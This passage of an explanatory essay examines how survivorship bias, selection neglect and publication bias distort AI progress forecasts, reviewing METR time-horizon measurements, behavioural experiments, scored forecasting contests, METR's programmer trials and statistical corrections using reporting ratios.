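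The strongest models have since reached the limit of what METR's current tasks can reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A trend line fitted only to the reliable measurements would omit the most capable models, whereas survivorship bias usually omits the failures.

Survivorship also affects the human completion times used to measure AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calculates most task lengths from the times of people who finished the task. If slower people are more likely to give up, the recorded lengths are too short, and so are the models' time horizons. METR also suspects an opposite error, because its testers know less about a task than an employee would and probably take longer.

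Researchers also select which benchmarks to use. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to become too easy to separate the best models within one to three years, as MMLU did. Scores near zero are also uninformative, so researchers prefer tests that models can partly do. Models are likely to be improving on those tests.

The index handles solved benchmarks well because it keeps the old results and uses them to estimate each test's difficulty. It cannot cover tasks that seemed so hopeless that nobody built tests for them. Suppose AI is improving steadily at 60 of 100 kinds of work and not at all at the other 40. If nearly all the benchmarks come from the 60, the index will rise smoothly, and a forecaster who applies it to all 100 will be wrong about the other 40. Epoch AI does publish some tests that models do badly on, such as a board game introduced in July 2026 to see whether AI can learn from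 experience.

A test may also look hopeless because it contains errors. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in about 40% of its problems, so a perfect model might have appeared to stall at around 60%. Epoch AI now rescales those scores to allow for the errors. It also takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking time. This is a form of best-of-N selection, and it would make the index rise slightly too fast if newer models come with more settings.

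### When a record line is the right one

Forecasters who use these lines can defend them well against the charge of survivorship bias. The best systems so far are the relevant data for forecasting what the best AI system will be able to do in 2028, and averaging in weaker ones would make the forecast worse. A government worried about AI-designed weapons has to plan for the most capable model, just as someone forecasting the size of the most valuable firm should look at bold firms.

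This works as long as the tasks stay comparable, the effort behind the records keeps growing as it did before, and the public records are the real ones. The last condition is no longer safe to assume. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found a faster trend than the company's published figure, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

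The answer does not apply to ordinary use. A hospital that buys a cheap model, or a firm that wants an agent to work without supervision, will get performance well below the record. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

The choice of which technology to follow can also bias a forecast. METR's trend line for AI progress starts in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model, because today's leading systems are also language models. Systems that learned to play games by trial and error looked at least as promising in 2019, but they are not on the chart because they could not attempt METR's tasks. Like the cost curve for solar panels, the trend follows a technology that succeeded. It is good evidence about the next few language models, which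 companies are spending heavily to improve, but not about how fast a new approach to AI would progress.

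## Why forecasters overlook missing failures, and which forecasts get heard

Most forecasters would agree that failed projects are less well documented than successful ones. They could correct for this by estimating the reporting ratio, or at least lower their forecasts a little. In experiments, many people do neither, even when they know exactly how the cases they see were chosen. This is called selection neglect, which means treating the cases one sees as a fair sample.

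### Averaging what is on the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants in Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others to reach three if necessary, and hid the rest. Participants knew these rules.

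In one task, participants saw a 150, usually guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate for each was 70. With those estimates, the average of all six numbers is 110, while the four visible numbers alone average 130. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw two 70s in place of the hidden numbers.

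An answer of 120 suggests that people corrected for half the problem, but few did so consistently. About half the participants answered consistently enough to reveal a method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers completely.

Most participants could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked for the average of ten draws that were all below 100, or all above it, almost 80% answered correctly. Their main difficulty seems to have been that they didn't think of the hidden numbers. A one-line hint to pay attention to those numbers cut the neglect by about half. Harder sums increased the neglect, even when correcting for the hidden numbers was no harder, apparently because the sums took up people's attention. Six practice tasks with feedback did not help, although repeated feedback made buyers in the disclosure experiment more suspicious of silence.

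People who work in finance also tend to overlook missing failures. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (2009), Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentiles for performance. If a company runs ten funds and their results are pure luck, its best fund will still rank at about the 91st percentile on average. Both novices and financial professionals treated the advertised results as typical, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. When the company was large and well known, a simple cue about its full set of funds was enough to correct the error.

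The warnings that American regulators require are less useful. Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen ran seven experiments for *Fooled by Success* (2021) and found that the warnings did not work, because investors believed that a good run would continue. Investors also learn nothing about a company's other funds from a warning that past performance may not last. Similarly, viewers of a robot video would learn more from "this was the best of 40 takes" than from "results may vary".

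### How good investors mislead their imitators

Failures missing from the record can also cause new ones. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, models investors who judge a project by looking at earlier projects that made the same impression on them, but who can see only those that somebody carried out.

In his main example, with figures added, half of all possible businesses would earn £100,000 and the other half nothing, and opening one costs £60,000. To an investor, a lucrative business is equally likely to look good or middling, and a poor one is equally likely to look bad or middling. Two investors may form different impressions of the same business. A business that looks middling is equally likely to be lucrative or poor, so it would earn £50,000 on average, which is less than it costs to open, and nobody should open it.

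If experienced investors follow this rule, they open only businesses that look good to them, and all of these are lucrative. Half of these businesses look middling to a newcomer who studies them. Since every middling-looking business he sees is lucrative, he concludes that middling businesses are safe and opens one.

If everyone invests as the newcomer does, some poor businesses open too, and the record becomes less misleading. Two thirds of the open businesses that look middling are now lucrative, which makes them seem worth about £67,000. This is still more than the cost, so investors keep making the same mistake. Out of 1,000 investors, the 250 with good-looking businesses make £10 million in total, and the 500 with middling-looking ones lose £5 million.

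The newcomer therefore does worst when the people he learns from choose well. A research agency that picks projects skilfully leaves a record in which even unremarkable-looking proposals nearly always succeeded. The error disappears if everyone forms the same impression of each project, because a newcomer then finds no record of successful projects that looked middling. Jehiel's investors each make only one decision and never learn from their own losses, so the model fits a first-time founder better than a fund that has backed hundreds of companies.

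In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) tested these predictions on 192 people in Berlin. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Players saw one die and then decided whether to pay €1 for a chance of winning €3.40, which was worth doing only on a 9 or a 10. A 6 meant a 15% chance of success. Players could also look up projects that others had chosen after seeing a different die. But among those projects, the ones with a 6 on the player's own die had succeeded about 30% of the time, which would have been just enough to justify investing.

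| What the player could look up | Share of die values on which players invested |
|---|---|
| Every project, including rejected ones | 28% |
| Only projects that others chose | 36% |
| The same, but one of the others was a robot that backed only winners | 42% |
| Only projects that others chose after seeing the same die | about 30% |

Jehiel's model predicts this order. The correct share was 20%, so people invested too much even with a complete record. Selection neglect explains only the additional error when the record was incomplete.

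A second, online experiment compared each person's choices in the dice game with their choices in two lotteries, one with the true chances of success stated and the other with the inflated chances implied by the record. About 80% of people played the dice game as if they at least partly believed the inflated chances. Some of them may have found the game confusing, because even people with no record to look up invested too much. But the share was almost the same in a version with a lower winning total, in which people without a record came closer to the right choices.

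Reducing the game to two dice made people less naive. Leading questions did not help, and neither did a table of how many projects earlier players had taken on. Enke's hint did help, but his participants only had to fill in a 70, while the probabilities for three dice are hard to work out. Reminding forecasters that failures are missing will probably do little good unless they also get an estimate of how many are missing.

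### Whether an early success is a first step

People also neglect selection when they interpret a breakthrough. When a machine does something impressive, they often assume that the field has moved closer to human-level AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a moon landing.

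Bar-Hillel had made a similar complaint about a 1959 paper on programs with common sense by John McCarthy, one of AI's founders. In comments reproduced in *Foundations of scientific research* (2012), he doubted that McCarthy had taken "even the first step" from his general plan to a working program. Dreyfus later argued in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that limited early success does not justify predicting that a project will ultimately succeed.

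The argument has a mixed record. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people had described as steps towards something much larger: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's methods proved of little use outside games, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. But GPT-3's successors, which are also large language models, now solve research problems in mathematics. A sceptic who made the same objection to all three systems in 2021 would have been wrong about GPT-3, the most important of them.

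Critics have also made the opposite mistake, treating slow progress as evidence that a goal was out of reach. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), Dreyfus in the 1960s saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving. Computers now do all four well. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 table tennis matches against people.

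Dreyfus was closer to right about timing. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Dreyfus was also right that the hand-written rules and logic of the 1960s would not lead to general intelligence. The systems that eventually succeeded at translation and pattern recognition came from a rival school, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe as statistical and inspired by neuroscience. But *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* suggests that his criticism also covered the perceptron, an early neural network from that school. The perceptron was a first step toward those later systems, although this was hard to see at the time.

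An early success is some evidence that the goal is near, but the evidence is weaker the more likely that success would have been with the goal still far away. A program that handles a few carefully chosen examples would probably have appeared in either case, so it should hardly change the forecast. A forecaster could also check how often celebrated first steps have led to the goal, as long as the count includes disappointments such as IBM's Watson.

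Repeated measurements are better than a single success because they show a rate of progress, but a forecaster also needs to know how far away the goal is. At the recent rate, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would take just over a year from July 2026 to reach 180 and more than six years to reach 250. Nobody knows which of these scores is closer to human-level AI, or whether a single score can represent it.

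### Why early dates for AI get published

Forecasts also go through filters before anyone reads them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons why the public record probably contains too many early dates for human-level AI.

People tend to state opinions they think others don't share, which favours forecasts with very early or very late dates. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years also has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book.

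Two of the reasons concern how people record forecasts. Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early collection of AI forecasts included Kurzweil's prediction that one would, but not Kapor's prediction. Forecasts of later AI can also go missing when the collector makes no mistake. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The median date across all ten authors is about 2050, but the median date in the books is about 2025.

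The last reason is that optimists are more likely to enter a field. Someone who thought in 2010 that AI would make little progress for a century had little reason to start a doctorate in it, so the experts journalists call are partly self-selected for optimism.

AI Impacts estimated the size of these effects by comparing public statements with surveys. Most of the five biases should be weaker in surveys, because people need little motivation to answer one and usually agree to take part before seeing the questions. The median predicted date was later in surveys than in public statements, by less than a decade "at a very rough estimate".

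This comparison is weak evidence about the size of the bias. Surveys and statements may also differ because people who write books about AI know more or less than those who answer questionnaires, or have different ideas of what counts as human-level. The comparison also can't reveal a bias that affects both groups equally. If only optimists become AI researchers, for example, surveys of AI researchers will be optimistic too. A gap of several years was fairly small when typical forecasts were decades away, but it would be large for a forecast of five years.

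Surveys also miss most of the people they are meant to represent. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the researchers it invited. If half of all researchers expected human-level AI by a certain date, and they were twice as likely as the others to reply, two thirds of the replies would give that date or an earlier one. The results could also skew toward later dates, because staff at the leading companies, who have seen the strongest models, may be too busy to reply or unable to discuss what they know.

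Inviting a wider range of people would help with some of this. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) calls it a common mistake to ask only older, well-established experts, and recommends panels that are mixed in age, career and speciality. But younger AI researchers also chose the field, so mixing ages would not remove the selection of optimists. Including people from other fields would reduce it, but they know less about AI. A survey alone can't show whether an insider's early date comes from optimism or better information. Finding out requires checking how insiders' earlier forecasts turned out.

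### The people who called it

A forecaster who correctly predicts something nearly everyone else missed becomes famous, and people pay more attention to their next forecast. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that this attention is often misplaced. Using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of professional economic forecasters, they found that forecasters who had correctly called extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

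Suppose, for example, that 80 out of 100 forecasters are careful. They predict 10% of the breakthroughs that are coming, and wrongly predict a breakthrough for 1% of other technologies. The other 20 toss a coin for each technology. When a breakthrough arrives, on average 8 careful forecasters and 10 coin-tossers will have predicted it, so more than half of the people who got it right were guessing. If 5% of technologies have a breakthrough, a careful forecaster who predicts one will be right about a third of the time, while a coin-tosser who predicts one will be right 5% of the time, no better than picking a technology at random.

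Looking for people with several such successes makes this worse. A forecaster who tosses a coin has a one in eight chance of correctly predicting three breakthroughs in a row, while a careful forecaster has a one in a thousand chance. The coin-tosser also predicts more breakthroughs that never come, but people have little reason to remember those.

Some people who predicted the AI results of 2026 had good reasons, and predicting breakthroughs is no longer extreme when they become common. The finding applies equally to pessimists who became known for predicting a slump. In either case, one famous correct forecast is poor evidence of skill without a list of the person's other forecasts.

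## Whether AI forecasts have erred towards optimism

A full list of past forecasts shows how often people are right and which way they tend to miss. If hidden failures were the main distortion, forecasters would overrate new technology and predict faster progress than occurred. Since 2021, several groups have collected AI forecasts with fixed dates and scoring rules, which makes it possible to check this. Forecasts of AI systems' test scores were more often too low than too high. Forecasts of how much people would use AI, and how much it would help them, were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

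### Successes that forecasters can't see

Some distortions make AI look weaker than it is. The simplest occurs when a developer hasn't released a strong model. OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers came from such a model, and counting unreleased models was the main reason METR's trend for Anthropic was faster than the published one. Scores can also stay secret long enough to affect a forecasting contest. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a participant in two contests wrote that they had skipped a question about MMLU because they knew GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Most of their rivals could not have known how high the score already was.

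Published failures also go out of date. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and found that extra runs added fewer and fewer new solutions. It estimated in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* that all the models it had tried would between them solve less than 70% of the problems, however often it ran them. That may well have been right for those models, but newer ones reached 94% by September 2026. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that this had probably been true at the time but that AI forecasters were now close.

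Another cause is weak elicitation, which means that testers put too little effort (prompts, tools, computing budget) into getting a model to show what it can do. Steinhardt knew of several techniques that would probably have raised the best MMLU score in 2023, but nobody had formally tested them on that benchmark, so the official record didn't reflect them. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, thinks AI agents might already be able to organise a child's birthday party, but only if someone spent more on setting them up and running them than a party is worth (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Until somebody does, forecasters can't tell whether the agents are unable to do it or just haven't been given enough support.

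Striking failures also attract attention, which can push the reporting ratio below 1. Suppose an AI agent handles 95% of its tasks correctly, and people are 20 times likelier to post about a failure than about a success. The agent succeeds 19 times for every failure, but readers see 19 successes for every 20 failures, so it appears to fail more than half the time. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a post on the software blog Birchtree, gives a small example. The writer remembered one METR finding, that AI slowed programmers down, because "it was all over the place", but came across METR's more favourable update only months after it appeared.

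### Forecasts of test scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started one of the earliest of these records. In August 2021 his group asked paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%.

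Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results. The forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 68%. Both scores were far outside the range the forecasters had thought plausible. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

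Hypermind limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have made the misses look worse. But Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, faced no such limit when Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 for a forecast. It gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3%, even by 2026.

The forecast of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark proved too low because Google released a result of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast came due. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have counted as too high if Google had released its result a day later.

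After this surprise, some forecasts improved. Steinhardt's own forecast for June 2023 was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were about as accurate, while Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier contests. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes probabilities between 7% and 20%, and the experts between 21% and 44%.

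Newer forecasts cover a wider range of tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest. Fifteen people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). His two forecasts in the table were higher than most of the panel's.

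| Test and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Metaculus, early 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
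| RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |

Forecasters sometimes overshot. The Metaculus figure for FrontierMath was 25 points too high, although a later Metaculus estimate of 42.4% was much better. On another Metaculus question, *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, forecasters gave about a 37% chance that the count of solved problems would be two or more by 1 May 2026, and the answer was one or fewer.

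Respondents to the AI Digest survey were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even so, four of their five benchmark forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly, which is evidence against the view that optimists generally expected too much. Some respondents had lowered their Cybench forecasts because they thought companies would hide high scores that might make their models look dangerous, but the companies published high scores.

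The expert panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show how quickly a forecast's starting point can go out of date. The time horizon here is the length of software task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The stated record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd dates that advance to April, so some of the panel were probably extrapolating from a record that an existing model had already doubled.

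The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the expert panel gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially assist with a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. Todd notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

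*AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that ran ahead of events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of its writers found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. At 75%, a change that the scenario put a year away would take 16 months. By August the estimate was 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The most aggressive well-known forecast was therefore only moderately too fast. The typical expert forecast of the same period underestimated the pace of progress.

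### Forecasts of use in the world

Driverless cars are the usual example of excessive optimism. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in each car. Its rival Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but expanded slowly to other cities.

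A member of the expert panel explains this gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He says driving ability improves faster than cities allow companies to use it, and compares the technology to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected the driverless share of rides to stay below 7% in 2027.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this prediction as "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it as missed. That grade is fair if the question is whether hospitals still need radiologists, but Hinton could still have been close to right about AI's ability to read particular kinds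 of scan as well as a radiologist.

By September 2026 the Ledger had settled five predictions and marked only one correct, that AI would win olympiad gold. The misses included predictions that in 2025 AI would write 90% of code and AI agents would join the workforce. But the site grades what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI", and confident forecasters attract more attention, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

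A forecast's grade also depends on who grades it. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 AI systems would "function more like employees". Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that passage fairly accurate, but the Ledger rated a similar prediction a failure.

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to an outdated baseline. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct baseline would still have given only $19.2 billion.

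Forecasts were again too low the next year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. They correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Cotra's predictions for 2026 separate kinds of work more clearly. For each of several areas, she named one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, and one had beaten a Pokémon game roughly as fast as a ten-year-old would. She found no documented case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far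 off.

### METR's trials of programmers

A randomised trial is the best test of a forecast about usefulness. In early 2025, METR asked experienced programmers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them about 20%.

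This is a clear case of over-optimism about AI among people who were using it every day, but it concerns the tools of February to June 2025. According to *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026), these were mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available at the time but soon out of date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both margins of error include a slowdown of up to 9%. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that posts citing the trial as proof of an 18% productivity gain misread it.

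METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. If a programmer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 20% overall. If the programmer leaves half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only a quarter of the remaining tasks benefit, and omitting these successes lowers the measured saving to 12.5%.

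Other problems are harder to correct for. Some programmers didn't finish all the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it was. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept tasks they disliked.

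METR thinks AI probably sped these programmers up by early 2026, and that the true time saving was probably larger than the trial found, though it can't say by how much. In May 2026 it turned to surveys, which it calls "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Their main flaw was clear in the first trial, where the programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Why forecasts of ability and use might differ

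The results loosely fit the idea that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it will be useful, although revenue and use at work both beat the forecasts. The evidence for over-optimism comes mainly from one trial and a few famous remarks, while the evidence on test scores comes from organised contests with hundreds of participants. Company leaders, who made several of those remarks, were also somewhat too optimistic about AI's capabilities. Todd finds that advances they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months.

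Hidden failures should have little effect on forecasts of a record score, because one success sets a record however many other attempts fail. They should do more to distort forecasts of how reliably AI works in ordinary use, where the programmers were too optimistic. Benchmark forecasts that were too low are therefore good evidence that hidden failures have not made people expect too much of the best models, but weak evidence about anything else.

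The choice of tasks could also produce the pattern. Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest on those. One forecaster had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, but raised the figure to about 20 times in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Cotra says she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Someone who forecasts AI's performance on a whole job from its scores on the checkable parts will be too optimistic about the job, even if they underestimate the scores.

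In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who underestimated AI also overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. General optimism or pessimism can't explain errors in both directions. If forecasters relied on announced plans, they would be too optimistic about construction projects, because developers delay or cancel most of the projects they announce. But subsidies, energy prices and interest rates also affect these projects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing failures.

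The low AI forecasts are also less independent than they look. If the four AI outcomes in that tournament had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models drove all of them, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four. Todd explains his own misses in a similar way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. If progress slows, forecasters who have learned to expect the faster trend could all be too optimistic at once.

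Scoring forecasts before they come due makes it easier to identify those that are too low than those that are too high. The actual figure can pass a forecast for the end of 2026 at any time, which proves the forecast too low, but nobody can show that a forecast is too high until the date arrives. Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026, and his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of the year may yet prove too high. The Cybench and OSWorld results do not have this problem, because the AI Digest survey had reached its closing date.

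Across a wider range of technologies, Fye et al. (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and so were those that used quantitative methods. The even split between early and late errors counts against a strong general bias towards optimism. However, the size of a timing error is known only once the predicted event has happened, so if the comparison left out events that had not happened yet, it left out many of the most over-optimistic forecasts.

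Fye et al. also found that expert methods produced the most forecasts that came true, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. This suggests that failures missing from the record did not mislead experts badly, since one would otherwise expect them to predict many things that never happened. However, the experts may have chosen safer events to predict.

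## Statistical corrections for unreported results

AI forecasts have missed in both directions, so a forecaster can't fix them by always lowering the estimate. A better correction starts from the reporting-ratio formula. The formula multiplies the true odds of success by the reporting ratio to give the odds that a forecaster sees, and division reverses it:

**true odds = observed odds ÷ reporting ratio**

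The forecaster rarely knows the ratio, but can try several values and see how much the answer changes.

### Trying several ratios

Suppose a forecaster finds reports of 40 successes and 10 failures, which are odds of 4 to 1.

| Assumed reporting ratio | True odds of success | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.2 to 1 | 17% |

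The first row covers cases where successes are harder to see than failures, such as when a developer keeps its best results secret or users post mainly about mistakes.

The test can also start from the success rate a decision requires. An investor who needs a rate of at least 50% can work out that the project would fall short only if successes were more than four times as likely to be reported as failures. It is usually easier to judge whether the reporting gap is that large than to guess the true success rate directly.

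Collecting more reports of the same kind reduces chance error but doesn't correct for unreported results. With 50 reports and an apparent success rate of 80%, chance error alone gives a range of about 67% to 89%. With 1,000 reports in the same proportions, that range would shrink to about 77% to 82%. But if successes were between 1 and 20 times as likely to be reported as failures, the true rate could still be anywhere from 17% to 80%.

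A forecaster who needs a single number can assign probabilities to different values of the ratio. If the ratio has a 25% chance of being 1, a 50% chance of being 5 and a 25% chance of being 20, the weighted average of the three corresponding success rates is 46%. Averaging the ratios first gives 7.75, which implies a success rate of 34%, but this is incorrect because the success rate doesn't fall in a straight line as the ratio rises.

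A smoother version puts a bell curve on the logarithm of the ratio, which treats doubling and halving as errors of equal size. If the curve is centred on a ratio of 5 and has 90% of its probability between 1.25 and 20, the true rate has a median of 44% and a 90% range of 17% to 76%. These figures assume that the reports provide no evidence about the ratio. If similar technologies have succeeded about 20% of the time, an apparent rate of 80% suggests that the ratio is high, so the forecaster should give high values more weight.

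### Journals compared with a complete record

Choosing those probabilities requires outside evidence. The simplest source is a complete list of a field's studies, such as the TESS archive of survey experiments. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, also used a complete record, but to check how far published results overstate what a technique achieves in practice.

DellaVigna and Linos studied nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter about an unpaid bill. Two American "nudge units", which test such changes for federal agencies and cities, had kept results from every trial they ran. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 similar trials from academic journals. Nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials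 and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

Selective publication does not explain the whole gap, because the published trials more often involved face-to-face contact or environmental choices, where effects tended to be larger. To separate the two causes, DellaVigna and Linos looked for signs of selection among the published trials. The strongest result was just above the usual threshold for significance in nine papers and just below it in only two. Chance alone would not normally produce such a sharp drop at the threshold.

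Their full model estimated that a trial without a significant result was a tenth as likely to be written up and published as a trial with one. Correcting for this selection lowered the journal average to 3.9 points, which accounted for about two thirds of the gap. When they also adjusted for differences in the kinds of nudge, selection explained 77% of the gap and those differences explained about 20%.

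The ratio of ten is imprecise, since the usual 95% confidence interval would include every value above about three. The estimated 66% share of the gap is also uncertain, with a standard error of 26 percentage points.

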